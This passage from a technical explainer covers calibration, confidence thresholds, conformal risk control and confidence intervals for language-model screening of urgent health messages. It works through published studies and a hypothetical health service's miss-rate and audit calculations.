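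The method that ignored the patient had by far the lowest ECE. Jev had the best Brier score, though its lead over DeepSeek Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol is small for a test with 62 cases. Jev recognised only 3 of the 37 points where it should have asked for more information. Its probabilities for that action alone had a Brier score of 0.203. A constant 27% would have scored 0.199, so Jev's probabilities were no more useful than the average.

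You and colleagues then asked Jev separately whether it had enough information to recommend care. It now correctly flagged 36 of the 37 points as needing more information, but also flagged 53 or 54 of the other 98, depending on the answer format. Rewording the question changed 15 to 17 of the 135 decisions. Operators should therefore recheck calibration after rewording a prompt.

The same five models had lower calibration errors, with an ECE of 0.07 to 0.14, when they judged whether emergency care was needed in 453 health conversations. You et al. used only conversations with a clear majority verdict from physicians, which may have excluded some of the hardest ones.

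In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested whether models detect that the right answer is missing from a question. They gave five models 500 medical exam questions, then replaced the right option in each with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". On the original questions, GPT-5 was right 83% of the time with an average confidence of 81%, and its ECE was 0.04. On the altered questions, it chose the new option only 19% of the time, its average confidence fell to 69%, and its ECE rose to 0.60.

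GPT-4o chose the new option more often, 38% of the time, but reported higher confidence in its wrong answers. It gave a wrong answer with at least 80% confidence on 43% of the altered questions, compared with 19% for GPT-5.

The test is somewhat unfair to the models because the questions still contained all their original information, so "none of these" would have been a more accurate option. But OmniMed-Jev showed the same weakness in Tang and Chen's test. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) also found that highly accurate models often answer medical questions when they should abstain. Giving models an explicit option to abstain helped far more than using larger models or advanced prompts.

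Tahermazandarani and colleagues also gave the models the original questions with added warnings that some clinical details might be missing. The warnings barely changed the models' confidence, which the researchers count as a failure. But no details were missing and accuracy stayed about the same, so GPT-5 would have become less well calibrated if it had lowered its confidence much.

### Overconfidence in one kind of case

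A model can be well calibrated on average and still be overconfident on one group of cases. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) looked for such groups using 45 invented patients whose memory problems came from either Alzheimer-type dementia or depression. Nazzal varied the strength of the evidence and whether it was clear, conflicting or incomplete, then gave each patient's description to GPT-4.1 nano with three different prompts. Nine of the patients had evenly balanced evidence and no right answer, which left 108 answers to grade.

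The model was cautious overall. It was right 93.5% of the time, but its average confidence was only 78.4%. Its confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an area under the curve of 0.876. But five of its seven errors were about patients with moderate evidence of dementia and some conflicting signs of depression. In that group, 4 of its 9 answers were right (44%), and its average confidence was 73%.

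Nine answers about three invented patients are weak evidence of overconfidence. Even if the answers were independent, the 95% interval for the accuracy would run from 14% to 79%, which includes 73%. Nazzal also compared 12 groups, and the worst of 12 small groups will often look bad by chance.

The comparison across all 135 answers is more reliable. Missing information lowered the model's confidence by about 5 points, but conflicting information did not lower it noticeably. GPT-5.5 made no errors on the same cases, so finding its weak spots would require harder cases.

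A service can look for similar problems by drawing a reliability diagram for each important type of message, such as those that mention both anxiety and chest pain. If the model is overconfident about one type and underconfident about the rest, recalibrating all messages together won't correct both errors. Recalibrating each type separately could, but each would need enough labelled urgent messages.

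### Confidence in literature screening

In *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER*, Godhwani and Benrimoh (2025) had language models screen titles and abstracts for two systematic reviews and give a confidence score with each decision. The first review had included 63 of 821 papers, and the second 71 of 7,741.

Models that found more of the relevant papers often had less reliable confidence scores. In the first review, GPT-5 mini found all 63 papers and had an ECE of 0.53, while Claude Sonnet found 33 and had an ECE of 0.38. In the second, a prompt that favoured inclusion helped Grok 4 Fast find 60 papers instead of 31, but the model's ECE rose from 0.58 to 0.76. One exception was Claude Haiku, which had the worst ECE in the first review, 0.69, and still missed nine papers.

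These calibration figures are hard to interpret. GPT-5 mini correctly classified 80% of the papers in the first review. Even if it had been certain of every decision, its ECE would have been only 0.20, far below the reported 0.53. Either its confidence was far too low on many papers, or the analysis compared its confidence in its decisions with whether the papers were relevant. In the second case, a model that correctly rejected a paper with 95% confidence would be counted as wrong.

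Godhwani and Benrimoh also tried pairs of models, in which one model reviewed the other's decisions, and averaged their confidence. This greatly reduced the reported calibration errors. But one pair, which included a paper only if both models agreed, missed 49 of the 71 relevant papers in the second review and still had the lowest Brier score in the study, 0.03. The Brier score is an average over all papers, and less than 1% of them were relevant, so these misses had little effect on it.

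### Are frontier models well calibrated?

The evidence that frontier models are now well calibrated comes mainly from multiple-choice questions that list the right answer among the options. It includes Claude Opus 4.6's results on the 200 unpublished questions and GPT-5's ECE of 0.04 on medical exam questions. GPT-5 did not stay well calibrated when the right answer was removed. On the triage cases, the newer GPT-5.6 models had an ECE of 0.20 to 0.24, although turning off reasoning may have worsened their calibration.

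Tang and Chen take the opposite view of medical models, summarising earlier studies as showing that neither stated confidence nor token probabilities are much help in telling whether an answer is right. Those studies include Testoni and Calixto's test of open-weight models that wrote long answers. The summary is too pessimistic for some newer models and narrower tasks. GPT-4.1 nano's confidence separated right from wrong answers well in the dementia cases, and Gemini 3 Pro's did so on the ultrasound quiz when the researchers combined 20 runs.

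Results from autumn 2026 are also mixed. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models that answer questions by searching for evidence. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the plain version of the questions and slightly overconfident when the evidence was buried. GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost every answer a confidence above 90%. On the plain version, those answers had an average confidence of 98.5%, but only 83% were right.

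In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. The model then attempted the 87 that remained after an audit. The probabilities had an area under the curve of 0.714, so they gave some indication of which attempts would succeed. No calibration tests of models released since October appear to be public yet.

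A health service should therefore expect a current model's scores to help rank its messages, but it shouldn't read them as probabilities until it has checked them on its own labelled messages. Recalibration won't help the service find the wrong answers if the model gives nearly every answer the same high confidence. GPT-5.6 Sol did this, and recalibration could only lower its confidence from 98% to about 83%.

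## Setting the threshold and sending doubtful cases to a person

A lower threshold catches more of the urgent messages but gives staff more to read. The table shows the results of applying several thresholds to the uncalibrated scores from the calibration example, assuming a nurse needs two minutes per message.

| Threshold | Messages flagged | Urgent messages missed | False alarms | Nurse hours a year | Extra messages read per extra urgent one found |
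|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 600 | 640 | 240 | 20 | 1.7 |
| 0.6 | 1,800 | 400 | 1,200 | 60 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 4,800 | 220 | 4,020 | 160 | 17 |
| 0.2 | 10,800 | 100 | 9,900 | 360 | 50 |
| 0 | 100,000 | 0 | 99,000 | 3,333 | 892 |

The last column is the most useful for choosing a threshold. At 0.2, the nurse reads an average of 12 messages for every urgent one. But lowering the threshold from 0.4 to 0.2 adds 6,000 messages, of which only 120, or one in 50, are urgent. By the cost rule, lowering it is worthwhile if a miss is more than 49 times as bad as a false alarm.

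Because urgent messages are rare, the number of messages people have to read depends mostly on specificity. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which presents a way to set thresholds for language models, gives the example of an email filter with a 1% false-positive rate that still sends analysts 500 legitimate emails a day. In the health service, a one-point change in specificity changes the number of messages read by 990 a year, while a one-point change in sensitivity changes it by 10.

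### Fewer misses through caution

A model can miss fewer cases than clinicians do simply because it flags more patients. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.5 Thinking with two intensive care specialists on 216 patients who had bled around the brain from a burst aneurysm. Sixty of these patients developed delayed cerebral ischaemia, a loss of blood flow to part of the brain that can occur in the two weeks after the bleed.

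The model and the specialists rated each patient's risk as low, moderate or high, first from the day 1 records and then with days 3 and 5 added. The table shows how many of the 60 patients they wrongly rated as low risk, which the researchers call false reassurance.

| Records available | GPT-5.5 Thinking | Specialist 1 | Specialist 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 7 | 9 | 14 |
| Days 1 and 3 | 3 | 7 | 12 |
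| Days 1, 3 and 5 | 2 | 9 | 10 |

The model separated patients no better than the specialists did, with an area under the curve of 0.70 to 0.75 compared with their 0.71 to 0.76. But it used the "low" rating less often, in 22% of its evaluations compared with about 40% of theirs. Among patients who never developed the complication, the model rated 30.5% as low risk, while the specialists rated about 53% as low risk.

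The model also gave a probability for each patient, which allows a fairer comparison with the specialists. With the records of days 1 and 3 and a threshold of 32%, it cleared 58% of the patients without the complication, slightly more than the specialists did. It missed 12 of the 60 patients who had the complication, which is no better than the specialists, who missed 7 and 12. This comparison still favours the model a little, because Ay and colleagues chose the threshold using the same patients.

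Extra caution may be right for a complication this serious, but the specialists could be just as cautious by calling fewer patients low risk. Any comparison of miss rates between a model and clinicians should therefore show how many cases each flagged.

### Letting the model decide only the clear cases

With selective referral, the model decides a case alone only if its score is clearly high or low, and a person decides the rest. The health service could set two thresholds, with the model clearing messages scoring below 0.2, sending those above 0.6 to a nurse at once, and putting those in between in a same-day queue.

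Urgent messages and doubtful ones both take up staff time, so Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) count both as human review in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*. They warn that treating flags as automated decisions would hide some of the staff's work. Such a screener saves staff time only on the cases it clears. The lower threshold determines how many urgent cases nobody reads, and the upper one determines how soon staff see the other urgent cases.

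Selective referral needs a score that shows which cases the model is likely to get wrong. In the ischaemia study, GPT-5.5's stated confidence would not have worked well for this. It averaged about 74% on correct predictions and 73% on incorrect ones, and about a quarter of the predictions with at least 75% confidence were wrong.

The usual way to test a confidence score is to plot the error rate against coverage, the share of cases that the model handles alone. The operator ranks the test cases by confidence, lets the model decide only the most confident tenth, and calculates the error rate among them. Then the operator adds the next tenth and recalculates, continuing until all the cases are included. If the score is useful, the error rate starts low and rises as doubtful cases are added, but if the score is useless, the curve is flat.

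*CRS-Triage* (2026) reports two points on such a curve for emergency department patients, using a penalty that weights triage errors by seriousness. On one dataset, the average penalty was 0.208 when the system handled 80% of patients and 0.291 when it handled 90%. The additional 10% of patients must therefore have had an average penalty of about 0.96, more than four times that of the first 80%. If a person triages these patients better than the system does, referring them removes a large share of the harm for little extra work. Even at 80% coverage, the system under-triaged 4.7% of the patients it handled.

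In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), a language model's own probabilities were so close together that the model could handle almost no cases alone if 95% of its decisions had to be right. A calibrated score that also used the frequency of terms in the text raised that share to 42% of cases, or 57.5% when the requirement was 90%.

Like overall accuracy, the curve can be misleading when positive cases are rare. At a threshold of 0.6, the health service's model handles 98.2% of messages without human review and is wrong about only 0.4% of those, but it misses 400 of the 1,000 urgent ones. *CURA* (2026), which uses language models to predict patients' risk, instead plots missed events against the workload saved, which is more useful for choosing a screening threshold.

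### A worked system for lung nodules

*ConfTriage* shows how the parts fit together. The system judges whether a nodule on a lung scan is benign or malignant. The language model never sees the scan. It reads one sentence that gives the nodule's size, position and features, such as how sharp its edge is. The system then works as follows:

1. The model states its confidence that the nodule is malignant.
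2. Platt scaling, fitted on separate nodules, turns that number into a calibrated probability.
3. If the probability is at least 0.28 away from 0.5, the model's answer stands. It therefore decides alone at or below 22% and at or above 78%.
4. All other nodules go to a second model trained on scan images.

In a test on 955 nodules, the combined system used the language model's answer for 76.5% of them. It was right 86.9% of the time, compared with 83.0% for the language model alone and 85.1% for the image model alone. The two models apparently made different mistakes, and confidence was a useful guide to which one to trust.

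Platt scaling halved the calibration error and raised the share of cases that the language model decided from 65.5% to 76.5%, with almost no change in performance. Much of the increase in cases decided is probably due to the fixed cut-off of 0.28, since a smaller cut-off might have produced a similar share without recalibration.

The design would need changes before anyone used it for screening. It treats misses and false alarms alike, so it can call a nodule benign when the calibrated chance of cancer is as high as 22%. At that level, "benign" is a better call than "malignant" only if a missed cancer is less than about 3.5 times as bad as a false alarm. The researchers chose the cut-off by looking for where further referrals stopped improving the F1 score, which gives equal weight to sensitivity and to the share of flags that are correct. A screening service would instead start from an acceptable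 miss rate.

In a comparison with the consensus of radiologists, lowering the threshold for calling a nodule malignant from 0.5 to 0.3 raised sensitivity from 94.2% to 96.7% but reduced specificity from 87.8% to 80.1%.

The test probably also made referral look easier than it is, because it left out nodules that the radiologists had given a middling malignancy rating, the ones a doctor would most want referred. The labels came from radiologists' ratings, not biopsies. The doubtful cases went to another model, so the results don't show how well a person would handle them.

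The researchers also calculate an upper limit on the system's error. For n test cases, the true error rate is below

measured error + √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n)

with probability 1 − δ. They tested the system on five groups of 191 nodules. For 95% confidence, the added margin is 8.9 percentage points, so the average measured error of 13.1% gives a limit of about 22%. In the worst group, the limit was 25.6%. The formula requires a cut-off chosen without the test cases, but the researchers chose theirs from the pooled predictions for all five groups. It also limits all errors together, so it guarantees nothing about missed cancers.

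### Aiming for a target miss rate

The simplest way to aim for a miss rate is to try thresholds on labelled cases until one meets the target. *Calibrating Large Language Model Probabilities to Achieve Target Recall*, presented by Abogunrin, Rey Sieiro and Lane at the ISPOR Europe conference in November 2025, gives an example. They used GPT-4o to screen titles and abstracts for a systematic review and took its token probabilities for "Include" and "Exclude". They used 20% of the records to recalibrate these probabilities with isotonic regression, another 20% to choose a threshold for their target recall, and the remaining 60% as a test set.

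On the test set, the screener found 83% of the relevant papers, and 56% of the papers it flagged were relevant. For a review with 100 relevant papers, the screener would flag about 148 papers and miss 17 relevant ones. Its 83% recall is far below the 95% that developers of screening tools usually aim for. It seems the threshold could be lowered, since reviewers would read fewer than two flagged papers for each relevant one. The conference abstract omits the recall target and the number of records, so readers can't tell whether the method hit its target.

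A threshold that only just meets a target on one set of cases will often fail on the next. Suppose the health service tunes its threshold on 200 urgent messages and picks the highest one that misses no more than 10 of them (5%). The threshold then has a 58% chance of a true miss rate above 5%.

### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, correct for this with a small safety margin. For a miss rate, the method has four steps:

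1. Freeze the screener and use it to score n positive cases that played no part in its design.
2. For each possible threshold, count the cases that score below it. These are the misses.
3. Choose the highest threshold at which (misses + 1) ÷ (n + 1) is no higher than the target.
4. If no threshold qualifies, flag everything.

With 200 urgent messages and a target of 5%, the service can allow nine misses, which give 10 ÷ 201, or 4.98%. Ten misses would give 11 ÷ 201, or 5.47%. The service therefore sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest score.

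To see why the rule works, suppose the next urgent message comes from the same source as the 200. Before anyone scores it, it is equally likely to take any rank among the 201. The screener will miss it only if it ranks among the ten lowest, and the chance of that is 10 in 201.

This argument works with any kind of score, calibrated or not. If the scores do a poor job of separating urgent messages from the rest, the guarantee still holds, but the threshold will be so low that the screener flags far too many messages.

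The service can apply the same rule to non-urgent messages to limit false alarms, as *ConformalGuard* does. This takes much less labelling because 99% of messages are non-urgent. But if no single threshold meets both targets, the service needs a better model or a different target.

### An average or a 95% guarantee

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their method on images of the gut, in which the model had to mark the pixels belonging to polyps. The target was to miss no more than 10% of those pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the images into tuning and test sets, the average miss rate was 9.87%, which met the target. But the standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10%.

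The health service faces the same problem because it draws only one tuning set. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the formula for how much the true miss rate varies from one tuning set to another. With 200 urgent messages and nine misses allowed, the rate follows a Beta(10, 191) distribution. Its average is just under 5%, but there is a 45% chance that the service's own rate is above 5%. There is a 90% chance that it lies between about 2.7% and 7.7%, which means 27 to 77 missed messages a year.

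The service may prefer 95% confidence that its own threshold meets the target. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) does this by requiring the upper confidence limit of the error rate to stay below the target. For a miss rate, *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) describes an exact calculation with the binomial distribution. If the true miss rate were 5%, a test on 200 urgent messages would produce four or fewer misses 2.6% of the time and five or fewer 6.2% of the time, so the service can allow at most four.

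Testing many thresholds would normally increase the chance that one passes by luck. *Learn then Test* (2021) avoids this by testing them in a fixed order. The service would start with the safest threshold, which flags everything, then raise it step by step until one fails, and use the last one that passed.

| Urgent tuning messages | Misses allowed if the average must be at most 5% | Misses allowed for 95% confidence |
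|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | Must flag everything |
| 59 | 2 | 0 |
| 200 | 9 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 49 | 38 |

The stronger guarantee produces more false alarms. With four misses allowed among 200 urgent messages, the expected miss rate is about 2.5%, half the target. The expected rate gets closer to the target as the tuning set grows, but finding even 200 urgent messages means drawing about 20,000 messages at random.

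When the tuning set is small, the miss rate at the threshold an operator actually uses can differ widely from the average. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about engineering models and proposes a guarantee for the single predictor in use. If the health service had only 19 urgent messages and set its threshold at the lowest score among them, the average guarantee would hold, but the true miss rate would have about a one in seven chance of being above 10%.

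An organisation that sets hundreds of thresholds, such as one for each systematic review, might reasonably accept the average because good and bad draws will roughly cancel out. A health service that uses one threshold for a year has more reason to want the 95% version.

### Guarantees about the wrong quantity

A conformal guarantee covers only the error rate that the operator chose to control. *RetinaGuard* (2026) uses conformal risk control to decide when an AI system may screen eye images without a doctor, and it limits unsafe automated decisions as a share of all cases. If the health service limited its misses to 1% of all messages, it could still miss every urgent one, provided that urgent messages made up no more than 1% of the total.

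Li and colleagues studied a model (not a language model) that predicts which lung cancer patients will die within two years. Of the 123 patients, 28 did. The system gave each patient a set of outcomes that it could not rule out, and a patient's case could skip human review only if the set excluded death. The target was for at least 90% of the sets to contain the true outcome.

After the researchers adjusted the scores for the lower death rate in this group, 91% of the sets contained the true outcome and only 42.5% of patients needed review. But among the patients who died, the system passed 39% without review. Most patients survived, so a threshold based on all of them mainly reflected the survivors. The health service avoids this error by using only urgent messages to set its threshold.

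### Groups and changing cases

Even a guarantee about misses applies only to the average across all patients. If 50 of the year's 1,000 urgent messages come from patients who write in a second language, the screener could miss all 50, catch the other 950, and still have an overall miss rate of 5%.

Shrestha and Kim (2026) applied the same kind of method to text extraction in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*. They had GPT-4.1 extract items such as drug names and side effects from 1,000 US drug labels. GPT-5-mini checked the items against the labels and judged 97.7% of them correct. The researchers wanted at most 5% of accepted items to be wrong. The 2.3% error rate already met that target, so a single threshold accepted every item.

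Accuracy was much lower in the section on use in children, where only 74.3% of the 1,954 items were correct. The single threshold would let through about 500 wrong items about children's medicines while still meeting the overall target. When Shrestha and Kim set a separate threshold for each section, the method rejected every item on use in children, 59.8% of those on drug interactions and 41.5% of those on contraindications.

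*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* gives the same remedy of tuning a separate threshold for each group. Each group then needs at least 59 urgent messages of its own to establish with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 5%, even if the screener misses none of them.

All these guarantees also assume that future cases resemble the tuning cases. In the earlier example, the screener missed 2% of the unmistakable urgent messages and 22% of the vague ones. If the share of vague messages rises from 40% to 60%, the overall miss rate rises from 10% to 14%, even with the same model and threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that an operator who knows how the mix has changed can weight the tuning cases to match, but the method doesn't detect the change. Thresholds can fail even on cases from the same benchmark. When You and colleagues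 set one on Jev's scores for a 10% false-alarm rate, the rate on new cases was 16 in 98.

### When a strict target flags nearly everything

If a model ranks some positive cases very low, meeting a strict target for the miss rate requires lowering the threshold enough to catch them. Of the 89,200 messages that the health service's model scores below 0.2, 100 are urgent. To bring the miss rate down to 5%, the service has to catch 50 of them. If scores below 0.2 carry no information about urgency, it must flag half of those 89,200 messages, and the nurse has to read 55,400 messages instead of 10,800. For a 1% target, the nurse would have to read about 91,000.

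Too few positive cases have a similar effect. Li and colleagues also tried setting a separate threshold on the patients who died. The system then released only 1.7% of those patients without review, but it sent 96% of all patients to a person. With a 10% target, the method needs at least nine deaths in the tuning set before it can release anyone, and the tuning sets averaged about seven.

They attribute the heavy review load mainly to this shortage. But when they enlarged the tuning sets to an average of about 14 deaths, the system still sent 85% of patients to review. Even with more data, the model probably ranked patients too poorly to achieve a low miss rate with little review.

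Shrestha and Kim found equally abrupt limits when two models extracted findings from 100 chest X-ray reports. With a target of at most 5% wrong items, the method rejected everything from both models. At 10%, it rejected 19.6% of the items from Llama 4 Maverick and 59.3% from GPT-4.1, though the two were about equally good at extraction. Llama's confidence better separated right items from wrong ones. For both models, the method rejected every item that described an uncertain finding, such as one worded "cannot be excluded".

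The accepted items didn't meet the 10% error target either. On the test reports, 12.4% of GPT-4.1's accepted items and 13.0% of Llama's were wrong. Shrestha and Kim say their method guarantees the target on average, but they chose the lowest threshold that met it on the tuning items, without adding the safety margin used in conformal risk control.

Adding that margin would not have been enough, because the proof for conformal risk control requires an error measure that moves in only one direction as the threshold rises. Misses can only increase, but the share of accepted items that are wrong can go up or down. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) warns that the standard rule can fail arbitrarily badly for such measures, and offers alternatives. According to *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), the possible excess over the target shrinks with the square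 root of the number of tuning cases, so halving the excess takes four times as many cases. The excess also grows slowly with the number of thresholds tried.

The extraction study controls errors among accepted items, which correspond to false alarms in screening. Before any filtering, GPT-4.1 missed 14% of the items physicians had marked in the X-ray reports, and Llama missed 18%. A threshold can't recover those items because the models never scored them.

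## Estimating the false-negative rate and its uncertainty

Once the service has frozen its model, prompt and threshold, it can run the screener on the test set and count the misses. The precision of the resulting miss rate depends on how many urgent messages the test contains. A test on 10,000 random messages sounds large, but only about 100 of them will be urgent, and the other 9,900 give no information about misses. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) gives the approximate variance of a sensitivity measured on N random cases:

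variance = sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ (N × prevalence)

The uncertainty in an estimated false-negative rate depends on how many positive cases the sample contains. The expected number is N × prevalence, where N is the number of messages sampled. At 1% prevalence, 10,000 messages would contain about 100 positive cases. If the model's sensitivity is 90%, the variance of the estimated false-negative rate is about 0.9 × 0.1 / 100 = 0.0009, which is a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Halving that standard deviation would take 40,000 messages.

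### Exact intervals

The exact 95% interval, or Clopper–Pearson interval, is calculated directly from the binomial distribution. Suppose a screener misses 4 of 50 urgent messages, or 8%. The upper limit is 19.2%, the true miss rate at which a test of this size would produce 4 or fewer misses 2.5% of the time. The lower limit is 2.2%, the rate at which it would produce 4 or more misses 2.5% of the time.

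The next table gives the exact interval for a measured miss rate of 10% in tests of different sizes.

| Urgent messages tested | Misses | 95% interval for the miss rate | Random messages needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.3% to 44.5% | 1,000 |
| 50 | 5 | 3.3% to 21.8% | 5,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 4.9% to 17.6% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 8.2% to 12.0% | 100,000 |

Many evaluations use a simpler formula, based on the normal distribution, that takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For 4 misses in 50, it gives an interval from 0.5% to 15.5%, with an upper limit almost 4 points lower than the exact one. If the screener misses nothing, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, even when the test is very small.

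Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the normal-approximation formula, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), for language model tests with many questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases. Only positive cases count toward a miss rate, and few triage studies have several hundred of them. The same paper found that bootstrapping, which recalculates the result on many random resamples of the test cases, also performs poorly on small tests. If the original test has no misses, every resample gives a miss rate of zero.

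Exact intervals are conservative. In a 20-case example in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012), exact 95% intervals contained the true rate 97.7% of the time on average, compared with 85.1% for normal intervals and 95.3% for Wilson intervals, another standard method. For 4 misses in 50, the Wilson interval runs from 3.2% to 18.8%, so choosing between it and the exact interval makes little practical difference.

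### The rule of three

When a test finds no misses, there is a quick way to calculate how high the true miss rate could still be. If the true rate is m, the chance of no misses among n positive cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for m gives approximately

upper limit = 3 ÷ n

This is a one-sided limit, with the whole 5% chance of error at the upper end. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is about 3.7 ÷ n, so anyone who reports a limit should say which kind it is.

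To show that the screener's miss rate is below 1%, the health service needs to test it on about 300 urgent messages and find no misses. Finding that many urgent messages means reading about 30,000 random ones, which takes 1,000 hours at two minutes each. If the screener misses one urgent message, the service needs 473 of them, and if it misses two, the service needs 628.

Even a good screener can easily fail this test. A screener with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of missing none of 299 urgent messages. With a true miss rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%.

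A perfect score on a small test is therefore weak evidence of a low miss rate. In *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage*, Psilopatis, Emons and colleagues (2026) gave three AI systems 20 invented cases of patients with side effects from cancer treatment. All three systems recommended urgent assessment in all 12 urgent cases, and the researchers conclude that the systems preserved the "safety floor" of the triage guideline. But with no misses in 12 cases, the 95% upper limit on each system's miss rate is 22% (one-sided) or 26% (two-sided). A gynaecology resident built the cases from the guideline's symptom descriptions, which probably made the urgent ones easier to recognise than real calls.

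### Three models on respiratory emergencies

In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) put 150 questions about breathing problems to three models in July 2026. Fifty of the questions described emergencies that needed an ambulance or an immediate hospital visit. The paper gives intervals for the share of acceptable answers to all 150 questions but not for under-triage of the emergencies, so the table adds exact intervals for under-triage.

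| Model | Emergencies under-triaged | 95% interval | Emergencies without an acceptable recommendation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4 of 50 (8%) | 2.2% to 19.2% | 8 of 50 (16%) | 7.2% to 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8 of 50 (16%) | 7.2% to 29.1% | 14 of 50 (28%) | 16.2% to 42.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 11 of 50 (22%) | 11.5% to 36.0% | 19 of 50 (38%) | 24.7% to 52.8% |

The counts of unacceptable and under-triaged answers should be closer together. These cases already had the highest urgency and could not be over-triaged, so any unacceptable answer that was not under-triaged must have lacked a clear recommendation. But ChatGPT-5.5 gave only two answers without a clear recommendation in the whole test, too few to explain the gap of four. The figures for the other two models conflict in the same way. Until someone resolves the conflict, ChatGPT-5.5's miss rate on these emergencies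 could be 8% or 16%, even before allowing for chance.

The overlap between the intervals for ChatGPT-5.5 and Grok 4.1 doesn't mean that the models were equally good. All three models answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison is better. Miller recommends this because the same questions tend to be hard for different models, and this comparison removes that shared variation.

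Xiao and colleagues report a p-value of 0.035 for under-triage of emergencies, meaning that equally good models would differ at least this much about 3.5% of the time. The test they used, Cochran's Q, can produce this value only if the 23 misses fell on 12 to 15 different questions, and if ChatGPT caught seven to nine emergencies that Grok missed and missed at most two that Grok caught. ChatGPT was therefore probably safer than Grok on questions like these, though its miss rate remains very uncertain.

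### The French emergency department study

An interval can be calculated correctly and still mislead. For the French triage model described earlier, Lansiaux and colleagues report a sensitivity of 87.8% on the 90 patients in the two most urgent classes, with a 95% interval of 79.2% to 93.7%, which is the exact binomial interval for 11 misses in 90.

However, those 90 are all the high-urgency patients in the full data set of 657, and about 71 of them were used to train the model. The researchers say they report performance on held-out patients, but only 131 patients were held out, about 19 of them highly urgent. The model scored perfectly on the training cases and about 0.5 on the held-out ones, which together give an overall accuracy of 90%, the same as the published figure.

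If the model made no errors on the training cases, all 11 misses came from the roughly 19 held-out patients. The miss rate on new patients would then be about 58%, with an interval from 33% to 80%, instead of the 12% that the published sensitivity implies.

Even if the model caught all four patients in the most urgent class, the upper limit for its miss rate in that class would be 60%.

These intervals account only for random sampling error, and this sample was far from random. Fewer than ten volunteer nurses made the recordings, which covered 0.9% of the department's visits. Lansiaux and colleagues think the nurses probably left out the sickest patients and the most chaotic shifts. A larger sample collected in the same way would narrow the intervals but not correct this bias.

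### Auditing the cleared messages

After the screener goes into use, the nurse reads all 10,800 flagged messages and finds 900 urgent ones. The service then only needs to estimate how many urgent messages are among the 89,200 it cleared. Suppose experts read 3,000 of these, drawn at random, and find 3 urgent ones. The estimated number of misses is

89,200 × 3 ÷ 3,000 = 89

and the estimated miss rate is 89 ÷ (900 + 89), or 9%.

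The exact confidence interval for 3 urgent messages in 3,000 is 0.02% to 0.29%. Across all the cleared messages, that is between 18 and 260 misses, or a miss rate between 2% and 22%. Reading 12,000 cleared messages and finding 13 urgent ones would narrow the range for the miss rate to about 5% to 16%.

The interval is wide because the audit found only three misses. If the service had tested 3,000 random messages from the whole year and missed 3 of 30 urgent ones, the interval would be 2% to 27%. Knowing the number of urgent messages among the flagged ones narrows the interval only slightly.

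Each urgent message in the audit represents about 30 in the full pile, so one wrong label changes the estimated miss rate by almost 3 percentage points. The service should have a second expert check every message that the first considers urgent or doubtful.

A service that publishes its estimate without an interval has an incentive to check as few messages as possible. Webber warns of this incentive in legal document searches, where lawyers may have to show that they found nearly all the relevant documents. If the health service checked 500 cleared messages, it would have a 57% chance of finding no urgent ones, which would let it report a sensitivity of 100%. With 3,000 messages, that chance falls to about 3%.

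The service must also estimate the urgent messages among the flagged ones if nobody reads all of those. Webber's method works for this case too:

1. Draw separate random samples of flagged and cleared cases and count the positives in each.
2. For each pile, calculate which totals are plausible given its sample, after adding half a case to both the positive and the negative count.
3. Draw a plausible total for each pile at random, calculate the sensitivity, and repeat this 40,000 times.
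4. Discard the highest and lowest 2.5% of the results.

In simulations of large legal searches, Webber's intervals contained the true sensitivity 95% of the time, compared with 86% for intervals from the normal formula. For one team in a 2009 competition, the normal formula gave a sensitivity between 49% and 107%, while Webber's method gave 45% to 93%. For the health service's audit of 3,000 messages, Webber's method gives a miss rate between about 3% and 21%, a slightly narrower range than the exact calculation gives.

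### Sampling where misses are likely

If the model's scores are informative, most misses will be just below the threshold. The service can use this by checking a larger share of those messages. It then estimates the misses in each group separately and adds them up:

total misses = Σ (messages in the group × urgent messages found ÷ messages checked)

Suppose the 6,000 cleared messages with the highest scores contain 90 of the 100 misses, and the other 83,200 contain 10. The service checks 3,000 messages as before, but takes 1,000 of them from the first group.

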